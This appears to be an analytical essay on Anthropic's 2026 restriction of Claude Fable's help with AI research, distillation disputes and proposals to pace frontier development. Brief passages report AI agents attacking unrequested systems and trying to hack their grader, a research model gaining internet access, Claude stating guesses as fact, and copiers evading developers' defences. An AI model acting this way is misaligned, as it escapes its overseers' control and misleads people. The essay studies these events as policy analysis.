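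But Anthropic has not promised to use its lead to be more cautious. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reported that in February the company dropped a pledge to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Wanting to stay ahead of less careful companies is consistent with refusing to help them catch up, but it also means Anthropic could use the time it gains to make its own models more capable.

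Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was keeping a stronger model for internal use but was not slowing development broadly. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 solved 62.8% of difficult problems drawn from Anthropic's past research, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that scored about 85% could replace its research staff. Keeping Model 2 private lets Anthropic use it for research while withholding its help from everyone else.

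The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that slowing the technology, if it could be done effectively, "would likely be a good thing". Restricting only customers is a poor way to slow it, because the leading company can keep going. The restriction may also slow some of the people who would use the extra time well. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable because their work was so close to the restricted category. The visible fallback removed the worst uncertainty, but these researchers can still lose Fable's help when the classifier flags their work.

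### Restricting help below the danger threshold

Two sections of the Fable 5 system card seem to conflict. In Section 2.3, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 is below its threshold for dangerous automated AI research, but in Section 1.5 it restricts Fable 5's help with that research.

A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation causes a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which Anthropic measures as a sustained doubling of the pace. Anthropic found that the model met neither condition. It reviewed 886 everyday uses of the model and found, among other errors, 41 cases in which Claude stated an unchecked guess as fact. AI was still meaningfully speeding up the company's work. METR also tested the model before release and thought it probably could not "fully and reliably automate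 R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks.

A critic could reasonably ask why help that is not yet dangerous at Anthropic is dangerous elsewhere. One answer is that the threshold and the restriction address different risks. The threshold marks the point at which automated research could itself transform AI progress or shift the balance of power. Section 1.5 is about the risk that another company, perhaps a less careful one, gets a powerful model sooner. A 1.5-fold speed-up would be below the threshold but would cut 12 months of research to 8. METR's criticism of the February report supports this answer, since it also concerned acceleration short of full automation.

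A company can also take precautions before a threshold is reached. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the August report, Anthropic calls a doubling of the pace "a potential early warning". Its greatest fear is that automated research might, within a year, produce the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale. A company that waited for that to begin would have little time to build and test a classifier.

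The same system card describes a similar decision about biology. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, but still added new classifiers to Fable 5. The comparison only partly supports Anthropic's case, because the biology result was close and uncertain, whereas Anthropic said the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers.

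The gap between the threshold and the restriction has since narrowed. In August, SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic still did not think AI had doubled its pace of progress but was "less confident in this assessment". In an amended securities filing in November, the company said it had met the threshold, mainly because of what it expected from future models. That makes the restriction on Fable 5.2 easier to defend than the original one was in June, but it also gives more reason to consider Anthropic's own use of AI for research when judging the safety argument.

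### States and weakly governed developers

The argument is stronger if the developer asking for help is controlled by an authoritarian state, or might hand its models to one. In the August report, Anthropic warned that such a state could build a lead in AI that kept growing, then use it to wage war and monitor its citizens. SecurityBrief Asia reported that Anthropic also feared foreign laboratories could use capabilities copied through distillation for military, intelligence and surveillance purposes, and that releasing the resulting models openly would spread the risk further.

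Understanding AI inferred that the Fable 5 restriction was aimed at rivals, "especially in China". Anthropic does not name a country in its system card. A classifier would make sense against a foreign company that is hard to sue, because it can block a request without a court case.

But a determined state could instead use another model, or split a project into requests that look harmless. It could also try to steal Claude's weights and run the model without Anthropic's classifiers. In the system card, Anthropic admitted that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. The same theft would give it the model's research ability. So the restriction works better against ordinary competitors than against the states that make the safety argument most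 compelling.

The restriction is also an imprecise way to protect the lead of democratic countries, because a laboratory in California or Paris can trigger the classifier just as one in Beijing can. If the main concern were authoritarian states, Anthropic could put more weight on who controls a customer and less on whether the customer is building a frontier model.

### The danger of one company pulling ahead

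Some critics think the restriction creates a safety risk of its own. If Fable greatly speeds up AI research, withholding this help makes it harder for other companies, universities and open-source developers to catch up. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* calls this "pulling up of the ladder" and warns that a small group at Anthropic could end up deciding what everyone else may do with advanced AI. Both this objection and Anthropic's reason for withholding the help get stronger as the model improves.

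Lambert argues in Interconnects that no private company will keep sole control of such a powerful technology. He expects governments will either take control of it or want it to be open, and he thinks an open ecosystem would be "a far safer outcome". People outside the leading companies can find faults that insiders missed and build alternatives if a leading company behaves badly, but they need capable models to do either well.

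Anthropic recognises part of this danger, warning in its February report that automated research could disrupt the balance of power within and between nations even if the AI stays under human control. Mowshowitz complains that the protections Anthropic plans for automated research, such as better security and monitoring, do not address the concentration of power. A company could guard its model perfectly and still use it to gain too much influence.

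Wider access also has dangers, because it gives careless developers the same capabilities and an open model cannot be recalled if it proves dangerous. But keeping other developers behind does not necessarily make the race less intense. Mowshowitz thinks companies push harder when they are behind, and that Anthropic's success has had this effect on OpenAI.

For now, the Fable restriction is too narrow to leave one company in control of AI. OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own, and most AI research falls outside the restricted category. The objection is stronger for models such as Model 2, which outsiders cannot use at all.

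## What commercial reasons do developers have for the same restriction?

A developer that cared nothing about safety could still want to withhold help with AI research, because other companies can use its frontier model to build their own. Selling access to a rival developer brings in revenue but makes that rival a stronger competitor later. If the developer loses more from the added competition than it earns from the sale, it does better by refusing the customer.

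### When refusing a customer pays

Economists call this tactic *raising rivals' costs*. It can work without driving the rival out of business, because a rival that has to buy worse help, hire more engineers or launch later is a weaker competitor.

In an invented example, developer A sells developer B $20 million of access a year. B spends $5 million of that on help with building its own model and $15 million on ordinary work, such as customer service. Serving B costs A 40% of the price, so A earns $12 million in profit, of which $3 million comes from the model-building help. That help lets B launch its model three months sooner. Each month that B's model is on sale costs A $10 million in profit, because some customers leave and A must cut prices to keep others.

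If A sells to B, it earns $12 million but loses $30 million to competition, so it is $18 million better off refusing. Refusing is more profitable whenever the months of delay multiplied by the monthly loss from competition exceeds the profit on the lost sales. In this example, A breaks even with a delay of only 1.2 months.

| What A does | Profit A gives up | Delay to B | Profit A protects | Net result for A |
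|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses all sales, and B has no good substitute | $12 million | 3 months | $30 million | +$18 million |
| Refuses all sales, but B buys similar help elsewhere | $12 million | Half a month | $5 million | −$7 million |
| Does the same, but sells most of the freed computing capacity to others | $2 million | Half a month | $5 million | +$3 million |
| Refuses only the model-building help, and B buys that elsewhere | $3 million | Half a month | $5 million | +$2 million |

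A good substitute can therefore make a complete refusal unprofitable. But refusing can still be profitable if the seller is short of computing capacity and has other customers waiting, or if it can withhold help with model-building and keep the rest of the rival's business. A classifier that flags requests by subject makes such selective refusal possible. Anthropic first expected its Fable 5 limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so it was probably risking very little revenue. Even a small competitive benefit could have made up for that loss, but a company acting purely for safety could also have accepted it easily.

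In theory, hidden degradation is the most profitable version of the restriction. B keeps paying full price and doesn't look for another supplier because it doesn't know it needs one. A loses no sales until somebody finds out, and then it may lose the trust of customers who were never its rivals. Anthropic gave a different reason for hiding the Fable limit, and it disclosed the policy in the system card, where a wary rival could have read it.

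A could also try to charge B enough to make up for the extra competition. It would need $2 million to cover its costs and $30 million to replace the lost profit, so it would have to charge at least $32 million for the model-building help. But if B's new model earns $6 million a month, launching three months early is worth only $18 million to B, and no price suits both companies. B gains less than A loses because competition has lowered prices, and customers keep the difference. When A refuses, those customers pay more for longer. If B's model mostly attracts new customers or takes them from a third developer, B may gain more than A loses, in which case A would do better to sell.

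Classifier errors cost the developer money too. A commenter on Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* reported that Fable had flagged a question about a little-known 2012 paper on reinforcement learning. A false positive like this annoys a paying customer without slowing down a rival, so even a developer that cared only about profit would want to avoid it.

### What the contracts forbid

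All three leading US developers had competing-use clauses before Fable 5 came out, but the clauses differ in scope. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid consumers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The May 2025 version of its business agreement has a similar rule with two exceptions. A business may use output to train a model that mainly sorts or classifies data, if it keeps the model to itself, and to customise OpenAI's models through OpenAI's services. The agreement normally rules out claims for lost profits, but it does not rule them out against a customer that breaks this rule or the others listed with it.

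Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using the service itself to develop competing models, whatever the customer does with the answers.

Anthropic's clause is the broadest. It bars customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models, and from helping anyone else do so. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the wording in *Use Restrictions and Competing Products*. Anthropic does not define "competing". Claude can write, program, search and analyse data, so the ban could cover many software companies if Anthropic read it literally. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* make an exception for customers who customise a model through Anthropic's own service.

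| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the ban | Using the model's answers | Using the service | Using the service |
| What the customer may not build | Competing models | Competing models | Any competing product or service |
| Does it cover repairing a rival's training code? | Probably, since code is also an answer | Yes | Yes |
| Exceptions | For businesses, private classifiers and OpenAI's own customisation services | None in the clause | Anything Anthropic expressly approves, and its own customisation service |

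By themselves, these clauses are commercial rules. None of them mentions safety, they apply to careful and careless competitors alike, and they would not stop a customer from building a dangerous model that competed with nobody.

Such clauses are also fairly routine. Anthropic uses the same sentence in its *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, even though few schools are likely to train a competing model. ConductAtlas counts this type of clause on 267 of the 352 platforms it follows, but that figure is too high to trust, since its examples from Mailchimp and Stripe have nothing to do with competition. Anthropic also did not write the clause for Fable. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, the business terms in force in October 2026 were dated 17 June 2025, almost a year before the model's release.

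### Three refusals in 2025

Anthropic refused customers in three well-known cases in 2025, and it gave a different kind of reason each time.

In June, Anthropic cut off most of the access that Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, had been buying directly. The news media had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude* quotes Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, as saying the company had received less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that the reported purchase was the main reason and said it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* reports that Kaplan also pointed to a shortage of computing capacity.

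Kaplan's two reasons match the conditions under which refusing to supply a customer is profitable. OpenAI was a direct competitor, and if capacity was short, Anthropic could sell Windsurf's share to someone else. *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (van Klinken, 2025) reports that Kaplan wanted that capacity to go to customers who would keep working with Anthropic. Van Klinken found the decision striking because, as far as was publicly known, Windsurf was still independent. Windsurf lost its supply because of a purchase that later fell through.

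Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's own access to Claude became public on 1 August, and this time Anthropic relied on its contract. Its spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, which he called "a direct violation of our terms of service" (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

OpenAI described its use differently. According to The American Bazaar, it had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models in coding, writing and safety, and it called this "industry standard". Anthropic said it would still allow benchmarking and safety evaluation, so comparison alone does not seem to have been the problem. Using Claude to write code for GPT-5 would much more clearly break the ban on building a competing product, but neither company published enough detail to show how much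 of this happened.

Technology companies cut off competitors in this way long before Anthropic did. Ali (2025), in *Anthropic cuts OpenAI's Claude API access over alleged terms-of-service breach*, recalls that Facebook blocked the video app Vine from its programming interface and that Salesforce limited rivals' access to data in Slack, its messaging service. Neither company was guarding against dangerous AI. These precedents show that a company can want this kind of restriction for ordinary business reasons, though they don't establish Anthropic's motives.

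The third refusal, in September 2025, was much wider. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Anthropic does not sell, such as China. Anthropic said that such owners could be forced to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that its models might end up serving a hostile military. It also raised a commercial concern, that these customers could use distillation to advance their own AI and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries.

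Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) cites an executive who told the Financial Times that Anthropic's leaders wanted to limit Beijing's military and intelligence use of the technology. The ban on Chinese-owned customers could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Anthropic could still have a commercial motive, because a company that raises its rivals' costs also gives up sales now to protect later profits. But the ban covers every Chinese-owned customer, including retailers and factories that will never build a model. Losing those sales doesn't protect Anthropic from competition, so security explains the ban's breadth better than commercial interest does.

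### The dispute over distillation

Developers have an even stronger commercial reason to block distillation than to refuse engineering help, because the copier can pay for an answer once and reuse it repeatedly. A former engineer at China's Alibaba described this appeal to Reuters, whose investigation AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

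Even very large campaigns bring the developer little money. Developers charge by the *token*, which is a word or part of a word. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would bring in $200,000. A developer that has spent far more than that on training will give up the revenue if doing so slows a competitor even slightly.

The US government took the developers' side on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described distillation as the core of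 these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

The advisory also describes how the companies got around the developers' defences. They spread requests over several cloud providers and resellers, so that no single provider saw the whole campaign, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. They used a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get past the ban on Chinese customers. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. They also checked the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures, so a determined copier might notice if a developer secretly weakened its answers.

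The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they condemn the scale of this distillation, its targeting of restricted capabilities and the breach of the developers' terms of use. Those terms are largely commercial, so the government is treating the breach of private contracts as part of a threat to national security. The harm it describes is also partly commercial, since it warns of rivals with shorter development times and lower costs, and of a threat to "U.S. technological leadership".

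According to AsiaOne, American officials had already raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, warning that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitment. This account comes from an unnamed US official, and China's internet regulator did not respond to Reuters.

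The Chinese reply is right that distillation is not illegal and that companies in many countries use it. But the reply does not address disguised accounts or broken contracts, which are the most specific parts of the American complaint.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the question, since the American view supports tighter controls and the Chinese view gives more credit to Chinese engineers. Reuters noted that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave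 developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. If engineering explains much of the progress, American developers have a commercial reason to withhold engineering help as well as to block copying.

### Secrets and shareholders

A model might also give away its developer's trade secrets. Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write most of their code. If the company trained later models on that code, or on records of its experiments, those models could learn unpublished methods for keeping a large training run stable or getting more work out of a chip. An outside engineer with a similar problem might then get the solution from the model without either side realising it was secret. US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, which gives a developer another reason to be careful about what competitors can learn from its model.

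Customers' secrets are less exposed because, according to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's business terms forbid it to train on what customers submit. However, customers can give permission under a programme described in the *Service Specific Terms*, and if a company did so, its methods might then help its competitors.

Protecting trade secrets would fit the subjects that Anthropic restricts, since developers keep much of what they know about training infrastructure and chip design secret. This motive fits the current fallback poorly, because Opus 5 answers the flagged requests without restriction. A company worried mainly about leaks would be more likely to block the request or search the answer for confidential material. Anthropic's published reasons were safety and its terms of service, so the trade-secret motive remains a guess.

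Critics can also point to Anthropic's plans to go public. Goldman reported that Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed the paperwork. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last private funding round before the filing. A valuation that high depends on large profits for years to come, and investors can more easily believe in those profits if competitors cannot use Claude to catch up. A 1% change in the valuation would be worth almost $10 billion, probably far more than Anthropic earned by helping rivals with their research.

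But the timing alone proves nothing, because companies prepare both share sales and major models for months, and the two could easily have fallen close together by chance. Anthropic's competing-use clause was already a year old, and in February the company had published its worry about speeding up other developers. A planned share sale also gives a company reasons not to annoy its customers, and the hidden limit annoyed them. The filing shows that Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake. Internal documents showing that staff had designed the restriction with investors in mind would be better evidence of motive.

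### Refusing competitors openly

A developer can defend such a restriction on commercial grounds alone. It has spent heavily on its model, and it has no general duty to supply companies that want to replace it, although competition law limits that freedom in some cases. If rivals could always buy the best model and use it to catch up, developers would also have less reason to pay for the next one. Kaplan gave a short version of this defence in his remark about Windsurf.

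The commercial explanation is also easier to support, because the developer only has to show that the customer is a competitor. To justify the same refusal on safety grounds, it has to defend all four premises of the safety argument.

Even so, a developer has reason to cite safety whether or not it is sincere, because the public and regulators are likely to be more sympathetic to a company that is preventing a disaster than to one that is protecting its profits. A sincere company may also cite safety because it is the real reason. Anthropic's choice not to give a purely commercial reason is therefore weak evidence either way.

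Lambert comes close to accepting the commercial defence. Although he objected to the secrecy, he had expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually. He also thinks a company's ability to treat users this way and still lead the market is a sign of concentrated power.

The defence of the restriction is weakest when it applies to people who don't compete with Anthropic. Lambert thinks the company should have set up a programme to give academics and non-profit researchers access without the safeguards. He argues that science cannot happen inside a single company because it advances when many independent people test one another's ideas. Anthropic could reply that rivals read the methods academics publish, but that reasoning would extend a company's right to turn away its competitors into a right to slow down anyone whose work might be useful to those competitors.

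## Who proposes to limit AI-driven research inside the leading developers?

Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5 leaves its own researchers free to use the model, and stronger unreleased ones, to build the next generation. An internal limit would restrict that use and slow the developer rather than its rivals. Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison, suggested the strictest version, in which the company with the best model stops using it for frontier research while everyone else keeps access. The developers' own proposals are milder. Most of the rules they have adopted so far govern how they secure and report on AI-driven research, and few limit its speed.

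### Thresholds in the developers' safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that sets capability levels at which the company must take extra precautions. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* a "voluntary framework", and the other two are also largely voluntary. All three include automated AI research among the capabilities they cover. The table gives Anthropic's current version, in force since July 2026, and the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

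| Policy and level | What triggers it | What the developer must then do | Does it require a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | A model could replace the research staff at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Pursue published goals on security, alignment and safeguards, and report on them | No |
| OpenAI, "High" self-improvement | The model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | Strengthen security | No |
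| OpenAI, "Critical" self-improvement | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Strengthen security, and review a safety case before large internal deployments | No |
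| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with stronger security | No |

Only OpenAI's Critical level calls for a halt, and the halt would probably come late. The level is reached when generational improvements, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, take about four weeks each for several months. By then, a company would already have built several generations at that pace. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules.

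The emphasis on security is consistent with the fear that someone will steal a model's weights and, with them, its research ability. But good security doesn't slow the company that owns the model, and it also protects that company's lead by keeping its methods from competitors.

### What happened when Anthropic crossed its threshold

Anthropic counts the pace of AI progress as doubled if capabilities improve as much in one year as they would have in two without AI's help. It clarified this in version 3.1 of its policy after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could have meant doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the pace of progress, because experiments and computing are also bottlenecks.

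*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two further conditions. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling that came only from hiring more staff or buying more chips would not count. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can treat the threshold as met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

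Anthropic relied on such an expectation, and on its overall rate of progress, when it said in its 10 November 2026 securities filing that it had met the threshold. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research. Relying on forecasts also makes sense for a safety rule, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research has happened. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier amendment that it had recognised one significant acceleration only afterwards.

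The consequences are modest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. One goal, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", is to record critical AI development and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. Other goals are ambitious security research and systematic alignment tests.

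Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished another goal on 6 October, five weeks before the announcement. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters and compared it with the efforts of outside bug bounty participants. This work may prevent misuse, but it does not affect the pace of AI research. Anthropic's policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

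Outsiders can check only part of this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusually broad access but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It had given almost the same reason for restricting Fable 5. The reason may be sincere here too, but the redactions prevent the public from examining the forecasts on which Anthropic based its decision.

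### Amodei's proposal for a waiting period

In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms, Fortune reported. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that this was "a genuine call to slow down" and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed.

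In September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

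Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators continuous access much like an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

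Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, contains a more specific internal limit. It outlines a US law with rules on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, the general pace of frontier AI, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could extend this period substantially.

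If a developer finished such a model on 1 March and the period lasted 60 days, its researchers could not use the model for this work until 30 April, but they could keep using the previous one. The rule slows the feedback loop without stopping research, and gives people time to examine a model before researchers use it to help design the next one.

Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei attributed the delay to higher safety standards rather than a specific incident, Ortutay reported. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the delay applies to pretraining and lasts until at least January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the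 release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the two-week trial would slow Anthropic more than the six-week training delay if the company made the trial permanent. Modeling by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, suggests that a permanent 14-day period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. A period of 60 to 90 days for every improved model would postpone full automation by about two months. These are median estimates from wide ranges, but they show why the announced length of a delay is a poor guide to its effect.

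These steps weaken the charge that Anthropic wants only other people to slow down, because the company now accepts some limits on its own research. But it has limited Fable's help to customers since June, with no announced end date, while its trial waiting period holds back its own researchers for two weeks per model. The comparison is not exact, since the customer restriction covers a narrow set of tasks and the waiting period covers capability research in general. A law written in Amodei's terms would treat a developer's staff and customers more equally, because its waiting period would apply to both.

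### What a shared limit would measure

A limit shared by several developers needs a measure they all accept. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using how well a model predicts text after pretraining. He also published OpenAI's own figures, although they show competitors where the company stands.

For each token of a test passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the correct one, the loss for that token is −ln *p*. Confident correct predictions have a loss near zero, and bad ones have a large loss. The *pretraining loss* is the average over all *N* tokens:

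*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

*Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross the first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which he expects to become less reliable.

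Davidmanheim objects that the companies' figures are not comparable, because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If the first company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,400, their average losses are 0.70 and 0.50. The second model then seems to have passed a limit that the first is only approaching. Developers could avoid this problem by using the same test text and measuring loss per character.

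Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but identified three weaknesses in using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised these weaknesses in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

First, pretraining loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the less capable model first.

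Developers could also manipulate the figure by training in a way that worsens the loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give almost no probability to any token containing a Z, which would raise its loss on ordinary text, but it could still reason well. They still think a perplexity limit would be good as one part of a wider system, and harder to manipulate than a rule that lets companies argue their own safety case.

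Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports a point from the same post that companies could use the delay to find better ways to train.

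Kaplan therefore wants developers to track three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is closest to the danger that an internal limit is supposed to address, but also the hardest to compare between companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides some relevant figures on the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how computing capacity is used.

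The choice of measure can favour one developer over another. A limit on loss per token would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it is, while a limit on final capability would restrict a company that is strong in reinforcement learning more. Each company could have good scientific reasons for the measure it prefers and still benefit from it, so an independent body would be better placed to choose.

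### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, but neither pause was a cap on acceleration. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it dealt with its safety procedures. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

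*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes OpenAI's second pause, which ended once the company had changed its containment, the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the strongest models continually test the barriers, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

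That review comes closest to an internal limit, since it can delay employees' use of a new model to build the next one. But OpenAI tests whether it can contain and control the model, so the review would not limit how much a model that passed could speed up research. The pauses show that a leading developer can interrupt frontier training for nearly two weeks and resume, which makes short internal limits look more practical.

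### Proposals from outside the companies

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes four safeguards for when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they trained and tested their systems, even when AI did the work. They should detect agents that misuse computing capacity, for example by starting an unauthorised training run, and quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic new capabilities. They should also secure their software against theft by people or AI systems. These measures aim to keep people in control of automated research and slow it only indirectly.

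*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, points out that a company can use its best model for months before the public learns that it exists. Many safety rules apply at release and so miss this period. The report recommends rules on who inside the company may use such a model and for what, an internal oversight board, confidential disclosure to selected outsiders, and joint emergency plans with governments. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is the kind of system these measures are meant for.

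The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, would restrict research itself. Lifland would rather cap the computing capacity a developer may use for AI research than adopt Amodei's general rule, which would block models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities. An inspector can count chips and hours more easily than judge whether a safety argument is convincing. Ideally, the group would pause AI research as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown.

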